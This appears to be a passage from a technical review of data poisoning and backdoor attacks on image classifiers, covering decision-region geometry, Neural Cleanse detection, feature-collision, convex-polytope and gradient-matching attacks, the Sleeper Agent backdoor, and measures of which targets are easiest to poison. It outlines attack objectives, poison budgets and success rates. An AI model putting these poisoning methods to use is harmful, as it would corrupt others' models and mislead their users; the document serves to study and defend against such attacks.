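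In ResNet-18, by contrast, Gu, Zheng and Aste found that once the network had reached the interpolation threshold, the neighbours of mislabelled images almost always belonged to the class named by the wrong label. The network had moved the images' features into the wrong cluster. Somepalli and colleagues saw mislabelled images in the middle of smooth regions in the same architecture, although the two groups trained it differently. The result also resembles Granziol's finding that the trigger in backdoored networks moved images of every class towards the attacker's class.

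### The shape of a backdoor

A backdoor needs a different kind of region from the one that forms around a single mislabelled image. A 3-by-3-pixel trigger fixes 27 of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, and the other 3,045 vary as much as they do in ordinary images. If the network gives nearly every triggered image the attacker's label, the region for that label must include nearly all of this variation. A high attack success rate on new images is therefore evidence of a broad region, or of many separate pieces that together cover the same images.

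Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this geometry into a way of detecting backdoors. They describe the trigger as adding a dimension to the space, along which a short step takes an input from any class into the attacked one. To look for such a shortcut, they search for a pattern Δ and a mask m that turn an image x into

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

The mask determines which pixels the pattern replaces, and the same mask and pattern must work for every image. For each label, the search finds the smallest mask that makes the network give that label to images from all the other classes. If a backdoor with a small trigger exists, the smallest mask for the attacked label is no larger than the trigger. The masks for other labels should be much larger.

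The method then looks for an outlier among the mask sizes using the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median (*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, 2022). Suppose a network with ten labels needs masks of 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80 pixels for nine of them, and 15 pixels for the tenth. The median is 69 and the median absolute deviation is 6.5. Multiplying this by the usual constant of about 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 9.6. The tenth label is then 5.6 of these units from the median, and none of the others is more than 1.2 away.

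The search can distinguish a broad region from a small island around one training point. To move every image into such an island, a patch would have to make all the images nearly identical, so its mask would have to cover almost all of each image. A small mask is possible only if the region for that label runs alongside the regions of all the other classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes this as the target class's region expanding along a new direction, towards the other classes.

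*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that searching for the smallest mask amounts to finding the smallest adversarial patch, and that clean networks also have such patches, though usually larger than those in backdoored networks. The search can also find only changes that apply in the same way to every image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, note that such searches miss backdoors triggered by a change of style, which affects each image's pixels differently. A network can therefore have a backdoor even if the smallest mask found is large.

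The solvable model of Seddik and Seddik gives an example of a broad region. Once the poisons have made the squared term negative, the boundary is a parabola. Inputs inside it are assigned to the class that the attacker wants misclassified, and inputs outside it to the attacker's class. The attacker's region therefore extends without limit along the trigger direction. Because the term is squared, the region also extends in the opposite direction, so a strong enough shift away from the trigger would activate the backdoor as well. Seddik and Seddik also show that the attack success rate in this model has a ceiling below 100% however strong the trigger is, and that learning features makes this ceiling easier to reach but does not raise it.

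### Recent measurements of poisoned networks

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) looks for the same asymmetry between classes in a network's hidden features. It computes the smallest shift in those features that makes the network predict each class. Backdoor training tends to bring the attacked class's boundary closer to the clean data, so an unusually small shift suggests that the class was attacked. The method is similar to *Neural Cleanse* but does not require the trigger to be a small patch of pixels.

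*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes earlier findings that small adversarial changes to clean images push them into the attacked class disproportionately often. Triggered images need many more optimisation steps before their label changes, and they then often return to their original class. This suggests that clean images lie close to the backdoor region and triggered images lie deep inside it. Somepalli and colleagues found that mislabelled images had smaller margins than correctly labelled ones. These results are only loosely comparable with those for triggered images, because the number of steps is not a distance and the margins were measured in random directions.

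*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) examines poisons in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Because the poisons share a trigger, their features form a tight cluster far from the clean data. When poisons are few, a poison's kth nearest neighbour is usually a distant clean image, so the distance to it can reveal the attack. As the share of poisons rises, the kth neighbour is more likely to be another poison, and the distance shrinks. As in Granziol's networks, such a cluster can look like an island in feature space without being one in pixel space.

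The region's shape may also depend on where the poisoned points are. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) finds that the sparsely populated space between classes is much easier to reshape than the dense interior of a class. Relabelling a few points there moves the boundary considerably and has little effect on the rest of the model. The paper's theoretical analysis links such points to an exponential expansion of the target class's region and bounds the loss of clean accuracy.

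None of these studies measures the size or number of decision regions as Somepalli and colleagues did. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compares clean and backdoored behaviour more broadly, using the visible change to the image, the separation of triggered images in feature space and the sensitivity of individual neurons or weights. These quantities can be used to detect a backdoor, but they do not measure how far its region extends. No published study appears to have repeated the fragmentation and margin measurements on poisoned networks of different widths.

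Label noise has to substitute for poison until someone measures the decision regions of poisoned networks, but it is an imperfect substitute. Somepalli and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of the training images, far more than most poisoners control. With so many wrong labels, the network has to bend its boundaries almost everywhere, whereas a few hundred might leave them much smoother, even near the interpolation threshold. Random errors also share no pattern, so the network must memorise them one by one, while backdoor poisons share a trigger that it can learn as a single feature. Clean-label poisons differ even more from label noise, because a network may not need to memorise them at all.

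## Experiments with clean-label attacks on networks trained from scratch

Feature collision and similar clean-label attacks place poisons near the target in feature space, so that a decision boundary that bends around the poisons also encloses the target. Such attacks often work when the features are frozen, but rarely on networks trained from scratch. The attacks that do work from scratch choose poisons for the weight updates they cause, without prescribing where the poisons should lie in feature space.

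### Poisons near the target

When Shafahi and colleagues attacked networks with frozen features, the boundary rotated 23 degrees, mostly during the first pass through the data, and the median confidence in the target's wrong label was 99.6%. The boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree, even with fifty poisons, when every layer of a pretrained network could change. Training changed the network's features instead.

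The attack with fifty poisons needed varied base images as well as the faint overlay of the target. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that a moderately sized network cannot learn features that distinguish the target from so many different images. Limited capacity seems an unlikely reason, since networks can fit random labels. The target is not in the training set, so the training loss does not depend on whether the network distinguishes it from the poisons.

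Even with frozen features, a poison close to the target may fail, because the boundary can pass between the two. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, worked out which arrangements of poisons leave no such gap. Let φ(t) be the features of the target and φ(p₁) to φ(pₖ) those of k poisons with the same label. Every linear classifier that gives the poisons this label also gives it to the target if and only if

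φ(t) = c₁φ(p₁) + … + cₖφ(pₖ), with every cᵢ ≥ 0 and c₁ + … + cₖ = 1.

The target must lie within the convex polytope whose corners are the poisons. The decision regions of a linear classifier are convex, so a region that contains all the corners also contains everything between them. But if the target lies outside the polytope, some flat boundary separates it from all the poisons.

For example, in a two-dimensional feature space with the target at (0, 0) and poisons at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), any straight boundary that keeps both poisons on the same side also keeps the target on that side. Poisons at (−0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5) are about four times closer to the target, but a horizontal line at height 0.25 separates them from it.

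This guarantee assumes that the victim fits the poisons, as an interpolating network does, and that the target stays inside the polytope after training. Zhu and colleagues altered five images of ships in a fine-tuning set of 500 CIFAR-10 images and tried to make networks classify particular images of frogs as ships. When the victims retrained only the last layer, the attack succeeded about half the time or more on most architectures, but it almost never succeeded when they retrained all layers.

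Building a polytope in several layers at once raised success above 60% on architectures that the attacker had used to prepare the poisons. GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from those architectures, remained very difficult to attack. All these victim networks started from pretrained weights.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both attacks on networks trained from scratch, with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and 100 trials on each of three architectures. Feature collision succeeded in 1.3% of trials and the convex polytope attack in 0.7%.

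One result shows that attacks based on proximity in feature space do not always fail against networks trained from scratch. Bullseye Polytope, a refinement that centres the poisons on the target, succeeded in only 2.3% of trials on CIFAR-10 but in 44% on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. In the TinyImageNet test, the attacker had a trained model of the victim's architecture, and there were only 25 trials, so the standard error is about 10 percentage points.

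### Looking ahead in training

Huang and colleagues did not specify where the poisons should lie. They optimised the effect of the poisons on training. In their two nested optimisations, they replaced the inner one, a complete training run, with two steps of training. Starting from a partly trained stand-in network with weights θ₀, they computed

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(X; θ₀) and θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(X; θ₁),

where X is the training data including the poisons, L is the training loss and α is the step size. They then measured how badly the network with weights θ₂ fitted the attacker's label for the target, and worked backwards through the two steps to find changes to the poisons' pixels that would reduce this loss.

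Poisons optimised on one stand-in network fitted its current weights too closely to work on new networks. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged over 24 stand-ins at different stages of training, and restarted each from new random weights when it finished training. In a separate comparison, removing the restarts reduced the success rate from 60% to 51%.

Huang and colleagues optimised their poisons using a loss that is negative when the network gives the target the attacker's label. The average loss fell from about 9 to about 4 during the optimisation but never went below zero, so any two steps of training on the poisons would not usually have changed the target's label. The networks trained on these poisons from start to finish did misclassify the target, because the effect builds up over thousands of small updates.

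The attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of trials on CIFAR-10 at a poison budget of 1%, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. It succeeded 72% of the time on ResNet20, a small residual network, when the altered images were of dogs and the target was a bird. The success rate fell most between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, but even one altered dog image occasionally worked.

To see whether an owner could notice the attack, Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks at each of three poison budgets (0%, 0.5% and 5%), all with the same target bird. The training and validation accuracy curves were indistinguishable across the three groups. However, the loss on the target, which an owner would not normally see, rose to about 12 in the clean networks, hovered around zero at 0.5% and fell to about −6 at 5%.

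Huang and colleagues also plotted the features of the poisons and the target. After a successful attack on a pretrained network with five poisons, the poisons were neither on top of the target nor among the images of its class, but the target had still crossed the decision boundary. This is good evidence against feature collision in the last layer, but it comes from fine-tuning rather than training from scratch.

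The plots for training from scratch are less clear-cut. The target drifted steadily into the poisons' class during training. The 50 poisons lay among images of the target's class in the early layers and joined their own class only in the last layer, where they were still shifted towards the target's side. Huang and colleagues infer that the poisons had taken on features of the target. These plots show two dimensions chosen to separate the two classes, so a poison that appears close to the target may be far from it in other dimensions. The plots are evidence that the poisons resembled the target's class, but not that they collided with the target itself.

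### Matching gradients

The attack by Geiping and colleagues does not simulate any training steps. If the target were in the training set with the attacker's label, training would move the weights against the gradient of the loss on that example, g(t). The clean-label rule forbids this, so the attacker looks for small changes to permitted images that push the weights in roughly the same direction. With g(pᵢ) as the gradient on the i-th poison, computed with its correct label, the attack minimises

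1 − cos(g(t), g(p₁) + … + g(pₖ)).

The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to match, so no single poison needs to resemble the target. Geiping and colleagues compute the gradients on one network already trained on clean data. They estimate that poisoning ImageNet this way takes less than four hours on a GPU, compared with more than 500 days for the look-ahead method.

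Gradient matching is closely connected to the kernel models. For a network with one output, the inner product of the loss gradients on two examples is their neural tangent kernel multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at each example. Gradient matching therefore makes the poisons, as a group, resemble the target in a space with one coordinate for every weight. This could be called a collision in that space, although the poisons need not be close to the target in pixels or in the last layer's features.

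Geiping and colleagues prove that aligned gradients lead ordinary training to reduce the attacker's loss. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, γ the angle between g and g(t), α the step size, and C a bound on how quickly g(t) can change as the weights move. A step of gradient descent lowers the attacker's loss if

αC < cos γ · ‖g(t)‖ / ‖g‖.

The published proposition inverts the ratio of lengths, but the proof leads to this form. For example, if both gradients have length 1, C = 1, α = 0.01 and cos γ = 0.1, one step lowers the loss by at least 0.00095. A thousand such steps lower it by about 0.95, which multiplies the probability of the attacker's label by 2.6, so even a weak alignment can change a prediction over a training run.

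In the second part of the proposition, g(t) shrinks to zero if cos γ eventually stays above some fixed positive number. This condition on cos γ is the strongest assumption, because the attacker aligns the gradients at one setting of the weights, while the victim's network starts from a different random initialisation and passes through thousands of other settings. The result also doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds, because the gradient can vanish where the attacker's loss is still high.

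Geiping and colleagues checked the assumption by measuring the alignment while a ResNet-18 trained. At first it was positive with and without poisons. It then became negative in the clean network, where training worked against the attacker's label, but stayed positive in the poisoned network until the end. In the example they measured, alignment therefore carried over to weights that the attacker never saw.

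### Success rates

Geiping and colleagues compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 1%.

| Attack | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| Two-step look-ahead | 35.00% | 42.50% |

Most attacks on the six-layer network could alter each pixel by up to twice as much as those on the ResNet-18, except the look-ahead attack, which did better with the smaller limit. The table shows that the two attacks that rely on proximity in the last layer's features can work on a shallow network trained from scratch. Because the pixel limits differed, it does not show whether these attacks failed on the ResNet-18 because of its depth or because of the smaller changes.

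Gradient matching had lower success rates on the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which allows only small changes to each image. Poisons prepared on a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials on new ResNet-18 networks but in only 8% on VGG11. On MobileNetV2, Geiping and colleagues reported 36% success, while Schwarzschild and colleagues reported 25%. Success on VGG11 rose to 35% when the attacker prepared the poisons on models of all three architectures, so the weak transfer was partly due to preparing them on only one.

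On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training images was enough for an 80% success rate on ResNet-18. The experiment had ten targets and trained one network for each, so the standard error is about 13 percentage points. The poisons all come from one class, and they make up a large share of it, since 0.05% of a million images is about 500, or half the images in an average class. By comparison, 1% of CIFAR-10 is a tenth of one class.

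Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes to test how much of a class one contributor might control. For each class, the largest single source supplied 5 to 14 of the first 100 images. An attacker relying on one website might therefore reach the CIFAR-10 poisoning budget but not the ImageNet one.

Both groups also attacked Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trained image classifiers without disclosing the architecture or the training procedure. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons prepared on ResNet20. At a poison budget of 0.5%, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded, with little effect on validation accuracy.

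Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to a service that trains models on uploaded data, aiming to have one photograph of an otter classified as a Labrador retriever. Labrador retriever was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five predictions in all of them. The attack needed larger pixel changes than their other ImageNet experiments, and they poisoned 0.1% of the training images, roughly as many as a whole class contains. The result shows that the poison keeps some of its influence when the attacker doesn't know the system, but five runs are too few to estimate the success rate reliably.

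These figures date from 2020 and do not indicate what a current attacker could achieve. Gradient matching is still a common test case. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that gradient matching succeeded in 35% of 100 new tests on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues found it generally effective, with large differences between targets. In October 2026 Han and colleagues evaluated a defence against gradient matching, feature collision and a newer clean-label backdoor, Wicked Oddities. Wicked Oddities keeps the trigger fixed and selects the images to poison.

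### A backdoor without a trigger in the training data

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) extended gradient matching from single targets to backdoors. The attacker chooses a small coloured patch as the trigger and wants the network to classify, for example, any dog with the patch as a cat. The poisons are slightly altered, correctly labelled pictures of cats, none of which contains the patch. The attack matches the average gradient for many dogs with the patch, computed with the label "cat", rather than the gradient for one target.

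Two additions greatly increased the attack success rate. The first was to choose images with large gradients as poisons, since an image the network already classifies confidently hardly affects the weights. The second was to retrain the stand-in network on the poisoned data several times during the optimisation, so that the poisons were adapted to a network already trained on them. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 1%, the attack success rate was 34% with neither addition, 63% with image selection alone, 59% with retraining alone and 85% with both.

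With both additions, average clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% for networks trained without poisons. On clean images of the class under attack, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.5%, a difference about as large as the standard error. The attack's success rate dropped with fewer poisons, to 50% with 100 images and 25% with 50.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05%, the attack success rate was 44%. Clean accuracy was about two percentage points lower than the clean model's. An owner might notice this drop if they had a clean model for comparison.

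Two earlier clean-label backdoors had average success rates of about 4% under the same conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the original experiment for one of them, which also involved training from scratch, and the attack succeeded 86% of the time. Its success rate fell to 1% when training combined data normalisation with random crops and flips, both standard practices. Souri and colleagues add that the attack's trigger was clearly visible in the training images and that the attack failed when they made the trigger faint.

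Small regions around the poisons do not easily explain this backdoor. The network classifies most dogs with the patch as cats, including dogs that the attacker never used, although no training image contains the patch. The altered region must therefore cover varied images that are far from every poison in pixel space.

*Neural Cleanse*, which searches for one small mask that moves images from all other classes into the attacked class, did not flag the attacked class in any of Souri and colleagues' experiments. They designed the trigger to work on images from only one class, so the region may lie close to that class's images but not to the others. A mask that works for every class might then not be small.

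### How poisons can move a distant target

A linear classifier with two features shows how a poison can affect a distant target without affecting nearer images. The first feature, u, measures how much an image resembles a dog rather than a bird. The second, v, is an unusual feature, such as bright red plumage, that is 0 in nearly all images. Dogs lie at (1, 0), ordinary birds at (−1, 0) and the target, a parrot, at (−1, 1). The classifier labels an image a dog if u + c·v is positive and a bird if it is negative. Clean data do not constrain c, and a network trained on them leaves it at 0.

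The attacker alters a picture of a dog so that its features move to (−0.15, 0.1). Feature collision attacks have shown that small changes to pixels can move features a long way. The network classifies this image as a dog only if c is above 1.5. The parrot's score, −1 + c, is then above 0.5, so the network classifies the parrot as a dog too.

The poison is closer to the ordinary birds (0.86 units) than to the parrot (1.24 units), but the network still classifies the ordinary birds correctly. The poison and the parrot share a feature that ordinary birds lack, and the network has a single weight for that feature. As in the three-coordinate backdoor, the altered region is a wedge that widens in a direction where clean data do not vary, and here it contains the parrot but none of the ordinary birds.

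Fitting the poison does not guarantee this result if the classifier can also shift its boundary. The rule "dog if u + 0.2 is positive" also fits the poison but classifies the parrot correctly. The outcome depends on which fit training finds. Both the look-ahead method and gradient matching are designed to influence this, which may be why they succeed where an attack that only arranges the poisons' positions fails.

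Several experiments support the view that poisons influence the target through the network's shared weights. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisons were distributed like clean images in the last layer's feature space and did not collide with the target. When they removed the 500 most unusual-looking images, they caught 248 poisons, compared with the 200 they expected to catch by removing images at random.

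The influence is also spread over many poisons. On ImageNet, the attack still succeeded in all five runs after the victim discarded a random half of the training data, and in 60% of runs after it discarded 70%. Huang and colleagues found that 500 poisons drawn from a set of 5,000 worked better than a set of 500 optimised by itself. In the convex polytope attack, by contrast, removing a single poison removes a corner of the polytope, which can leave the target outside it.

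Poisons can help even when their labels differ from the attacker's chosen label. Souri and colleagues achieved a success rate of 42% with 500 poisons drawn from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, whereas 50 poisons from the attacker's chosen class alone had achieved 25%. If a tenth of the 500 belonged to that class, they also included about 50 such images. The comparison is rough, because the attack chose images by the size of their gradients and the classes may not have been equally represented. But pockets around the poisons would not explain any help from other classes, since a pocket around an altered frog would carry the label "frog" and so could not make a network classify a dog as a cat.

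Huang and colleagues tried a more extreme version, in which altered birds labelled "bird" caused a target bird to lose that label. It worked in every trial with birds and in 95% of trials with aeroplanes. However, the attack altered every training image of the class, which is 10% of CIFAR-10. The result rules out pockets around the poisons as the cause, but it is little evidence of how local the damage was, because a network whose training birds were all altered might also misclassify many unaltered ones.

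### The size of the altered region

None of these attack studies measured how far the altered region around the target extends. Schwarzschild and colleagues came closest when they prepared poisons for one photograph and then tested the network on the mirror image of that photograph. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of the convex polytope attack fell from 88% to 40%. The difference fits Zhu and colleagues' argument that a polytope changes the labels in a larger part of feature space than a collision does.

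Both results come from fine-tuning networks that were pretrained without mirrored copies of their training images. Training from scratch usually includes such copies, so the resulting networks may respond more similarly to a photograph and its mirror image. A mirror image is also far from the original in pixel space, so the test cannot show whether the region is tiny or moderate in size.

Attacks on several targets at once give indirect evidence about the region that poisoning alters. With the budget fixed at 1%, the success rate of gradient matching on CIFAR-10 fell from 90% for one target to 65% per target for two and 36% for four. The targets in each attack belonged to the same class. If moving one target across the boundary usually moved other images of its class across too, adding targets should have lowered the success rate only slightly. The altered region therefore seems selective,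 although it may still extend far in directions where ordinary images do not lie.

Clean accuracy puts a weaker limit on the region than it might seem to. It differed by only about 0.1 percentage points between clean and poisoned networks in Geiping and colleagues' experiments, but more predictions than that may have changed. Some images may gain the correct label while others lose it, and a misclassified image can change to another wrong label without affecting accuracy. Comparing individual predictions would require many networks of each kind, because separately trained networks disagree on some images anyway. Applying Somepalli and colleagues' margin measurements to the target in both groups would show whether it lies in a narrow pocket or deep inside a broad region.

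## Why some targets are easier to poison than others

Success rates, such as the 90% that gradient matching reached on a ResNet-18, are averages, and individual targets differ a great deal. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the spread on CIFAR-10 in *Not All Samples Are Equal* (also titled *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*). They used gradient matching to try to move each of the first 100 test images of planes into each of the nine other classes, and trained eight networks from scratch for each of these 900 attacks.

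The attacks succeeded in 78.94% of attempts. However, 58.67% of the attacks worked on all eight networks, while 17.44% worked on three at most. Luck cannot explain this variation, because if every attack had the same 78.94% chance of success on each network, about 15% would have worked on all eight and about 1% on three or fewer.

Huang and colleagues had seen a similar spread with their look-ahead attack. When they used altered frog images to attack 20 different plane images, success depended more on the particular plane than it had on the pair of classes in their other tests. The optimisation of the poisons does not seem to cause this spread. For one target bird, they prepared six separate sets of 500 poisons and trained 300 networks on each set. The losses on the target had almost the same distribution for all six sets, and about half of the networks misclassified the bird each time.

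### Consistency during clean training

Xu and colleagues looked for ways to predict a target's vulnerability without attacking it. In a linear classifier, a small change to the model can flip a target that lies near the decision boundary, so the target's margin would be a natural predictor. They argue that this is inadequate for neural networks because it ignores how such networks train. They instead measure how often networks classify the target correctly while training on clean data, which they call ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA):

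EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1{fₘₙ(x) = y}.

Here M is the number of training runs, N is the number of epochs (passes through the data) in each run, fₘₙ(x) is the label that the network in run m gives the target x after epoch n, and y is the true label. The term in braces counts as 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three runs of five epochs give these labels to a photograph of a plane:

| Run | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
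|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird | plane | plane | plane | plane |
| 2 | ship | bird | plane | bird | plane |
| 3 | bird | ship | plane | plane | plane |

Nine of the fifteen labels are correct, so the EPA is 0.6. All three networks label this image correctly at the end of training, so a test of the finished networks would show nothing unusual about it.

An owner who doesn't know the true label can use the dominant prediction score, which replaces y with whichever label the networks give most often:

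DPS = maxc (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1{fₘₙ(x) = c}.

In the example, the DPS is also 0.6. If the photograph actually showed a bird, the DPS would still be 0.6, but the EPA would be only 4/15, or 0.27. The DPS is therefore the best substitute for the EPA when the most frequent label is right. The most frequent label was right for 99.55% of the CIFAR-10 test images in the top fifth by DPS, but for only about 46% of those in the bottom fifth.

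### Two measures that depend on the attacker's label

Neither score takes account of the label that the attacker wants. The poisoning distance does. Let w be the weights of a clean network and g the gradient, with respect to the weights, of its loss on the target with the attacker's label y′. The poisoning distance is the smallest single step against this gradient that produces the label:

δ = min{η > 0 : f(x; w − ηg) = y′}.

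A binary search finds δ without any training. Because δ is a step size, the weights move a distance of δ‖g‖, so two targets with the same δ can require weight changes of different lengths.

The last measure estimates how many poisons it would take to hold the network at the new weights, w′ = w − δg. At w′ the clean examples pull the weights back, and the poisons must cancel that pull. If ḡ is the average gradient on the clean data at w′ and there are c classes, the required share of poisons is at least

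τ = max{⟨w′, ḡ⟩ / W((c − 1)/e), 0}.

W is Lambert's function, the solution of W(z)·exp(W(z)) = z, and for ten classes the denominator is about 1.10. It is the most that one example can contribute to the cancellation in a linear classifier. (Xu and colleagues print c − 1/e inside W, but the algebra for a linear classifier gives (c − 1)/e.)

The bound applies to one particular set of weights, but an attacker can use any weights that misclassify the target, so an attack could succeed with a smaller share than τ. The class averages that Xu and colleagues report range from 0.04% to 0.34%, well below the 1% budget in their main experiments. In practice, τ is therefore more useful for ranking targets than for ruling out attacks.

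### Attacks on high-EPA and low-EPA targets

To test EPA, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each CIFAR-10 class. They attacked each image with all nine wrong labels and eight networks per label, for a total of 72,000 runs on ResNet-18. In the plane class, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on high-EPA images and 93.83% of the time on low-EPA images.

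Among three example images of cars, attacks succeeded more often against those with a lower EPA. They succeeded 22.22% of the time against the image with an EPA of 0.9988 (about one wrong label in 800), 90.28% of the time against the one with an EPA of 0.6775, and 98.61% of the time against the one with an EPA of 0.0275.

Clean networks nearly always misclassify the last of these cars, so some of the successful attacks on it may not have needed any poison. But a network gives an image only one label, so such errors can account for success in at most one in nine attacks on a target, or 11 percentage points, well below the 47-point gap between the two groups of planes. The car also shows that a low EPA does not always mean instability, since networks can misclassify an image quite consistently.

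Comparing EPA with final confidence avoids the problem of targets that the clean network already misclassifies. For attacks meant to make a network classify planes as birds, Xu and colleagues chose a second group of planes that had somewhat lower EPA but that the clean network still classified correctly, with more than 98% confidence, at the end of training.

| Group | Average EPA | Final confidence in "plane" | Attack success rate |
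|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 0.9955 | 99.85% | 46.8% |
| Lower EPA | 0.9249 | 99.99% | 90.5% |

The more vulnerable planes had slightly higher final confidence, which shows that a confident, correct prediction gives little protection. The selection kept confidence nearly constant, so confidence may still be informative in other cases. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) reports a similar result for text classifiers, where relabelling a small set of training examples could overturn some confident predictions.

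An EPA of 0.92 is also not very low. Over the 40 epochs of these training runs, it corresponds to about three wrong predictions, which could all come at the start. In this range, EPA may mostly measure how early a network learns an image.

### Smaller budgets and another architecture

Dogs are easy to poison at a budget of 1%, whatever their EPA. As Xu and colleagues reduced the budget, the two groups separated:

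| Poison budget | High-EPA dogs | Low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.75% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Adding poisons helped only a little against difficult targets. In another test with ten targets per group, attacks on high-EPA images succeeded 63.8% of the time at a budget of 1% and 72.5% at 5%, with no steady rise beyond 1.5%. Attacks on low-EPA images succeeded 70.0% of the time at a budget of 0.1%, about as often as attacks on high-EPA images with fifty times as many poisons.

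Results varied even more between targets on VGG-13, an older convolutional network. For the two attacker's labels that Xu and colleagues tried, gradient matching succeeded 9.4% and 21.9% of the time against high-EPA targets, 96.9% and 78.1% of the time against middle-EPA targets, and always against low-EPA targets. Bullseye Polytope almost never worked on high- or middle-EPA targets but succeeded about two-thirds of the time on low-EPA ones. These figures are rough, since all are multiples of 1/32, which would fit just four targets per group with eight runs each.

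On VGG-13, the attack success rate for the middle group was much closer to that of the easy targets than to that of the hard ones. The same was true for planes on ResNet-18, where the success rate averaged 78.94% over the first 100 images. Most CIFAR-10 images seem to be susceptible, with resistance limited to those that networks learn early and almost never get wrong. Nearly half of the attacks on even the most resistant planes succeeded. Xu and colleagues conclude that averages overstate how well attacks work on the hardest targets, and recommend that researchers report success on those separately.

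### Where the predictions fail

In a random sample of 200 plane images, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The standard error is about 0.07, so this correlation is barely distinguishable from zero, and the one for DPS, −0.095, is not. The correlations for Bullseye Polytope were stronger, at −0.511 for EPA and −0.390 for DPS.

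The weak result for gradient matching is consistent with the 72,000 runs, which compared the top and bottom 5% of each class's 1,000 test images. If success falls sharply only when EPA is very close to 1, EPA will make little difference for most targets in a random sample, and a linear correlation will miss much of the pattern. EPA is therefore useful for identifying extreme cases but is a poor guide to how easily an ordinary target can be poisoned.

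The poisoning distance and the budget bound are meant to make finer distinctions. For each class, Xu and colleagues compared the attacker's labels with the lowest and highest average success, excluding cases where a clean network already gave the target that label. An easier label should have a smaller δ and a smaller τ. Each measure ranked the two labels correctly in eight of the ten classes. The table shows the three classes where at least one measure was wrong, with the airplane class for comparison.

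| Target class | Success, hardest and easiest label | δ, hardest and easiest | τ, hardest and easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 57%, 74% | 0.119, 0.105 | 0.24%, 0.19% |
| Cat | 92%, 99% | 0.093, 0.095 | 0.05%, 0.04% |
| Dog | 91%, 98% | 0.115, 0.102 | 0.10%, 0.25% |
| Horse | 69%, 87% | 0.106, 0.137 | 0.08%, 0.12% |

Xu and colleagues point out that attack success differed little for cats and dogs, so there was little to predict. This does not explain the wrong predictions for horses, where success differed as much as it did for planes. Individual images also varied more in δ than the averages did. For planes, the standard deviation of δ was 0.03 to 0.04, while the two averages differed by only 0.014.

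Some classes are easier to poison than others, but the order differs between studies. Xu and colleagues found cats and dogs especially easy to poison and relate this to the network's lower clean accuracy on them, 82.66% for cats and 85.73% for dogs. Huang and colleagues tested every pair of classes and found frogs the easiest targets and trucks the hardest, whereas Xu and colleagues found these two about equally vulnerable. Huang and colleagues used a different attack and trained on only a tenth of CIFAR-10, with ten networks per pair.

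EPA failed on TinyImageNet. At a budget of 0.05%, gradient matching was least successful on the low-EPA targets, with rates of 25.0% and 53.1% for two choices of the attacker's label, compared with 65.6% and 78.1% on the high-EPA targets. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, arguing that with only 500 training images per class, predictions during training are too noisy to be informative. CIFAR-100 also has 500 images per class and could be used to test this explanation.

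A large number of classes may also make it harder for the attacker to get the particular wrong label they need. In TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, an image that networks often misclassify has 199 possible wrong labels, so it could be easy to move out of its own class but still hard to move into the attacker's chosen class.

### Instability is not a measured distance

Images with a low EPA probably tend to have smaller margins, though an individual target can be an exception. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, provide some indirect evidence for this. At each layer of a network, they classified each image by a vote among the 30 training images with the closest features. An image's prediction depth is the first layer from which this vote always agrees with the network's final answer. Networks learned images with a large prediction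 depth later in training, disagreed about them more from run to run, and on average had smaller margins around them. EPA depends on the first two of these properties, so it is probably related to the third.

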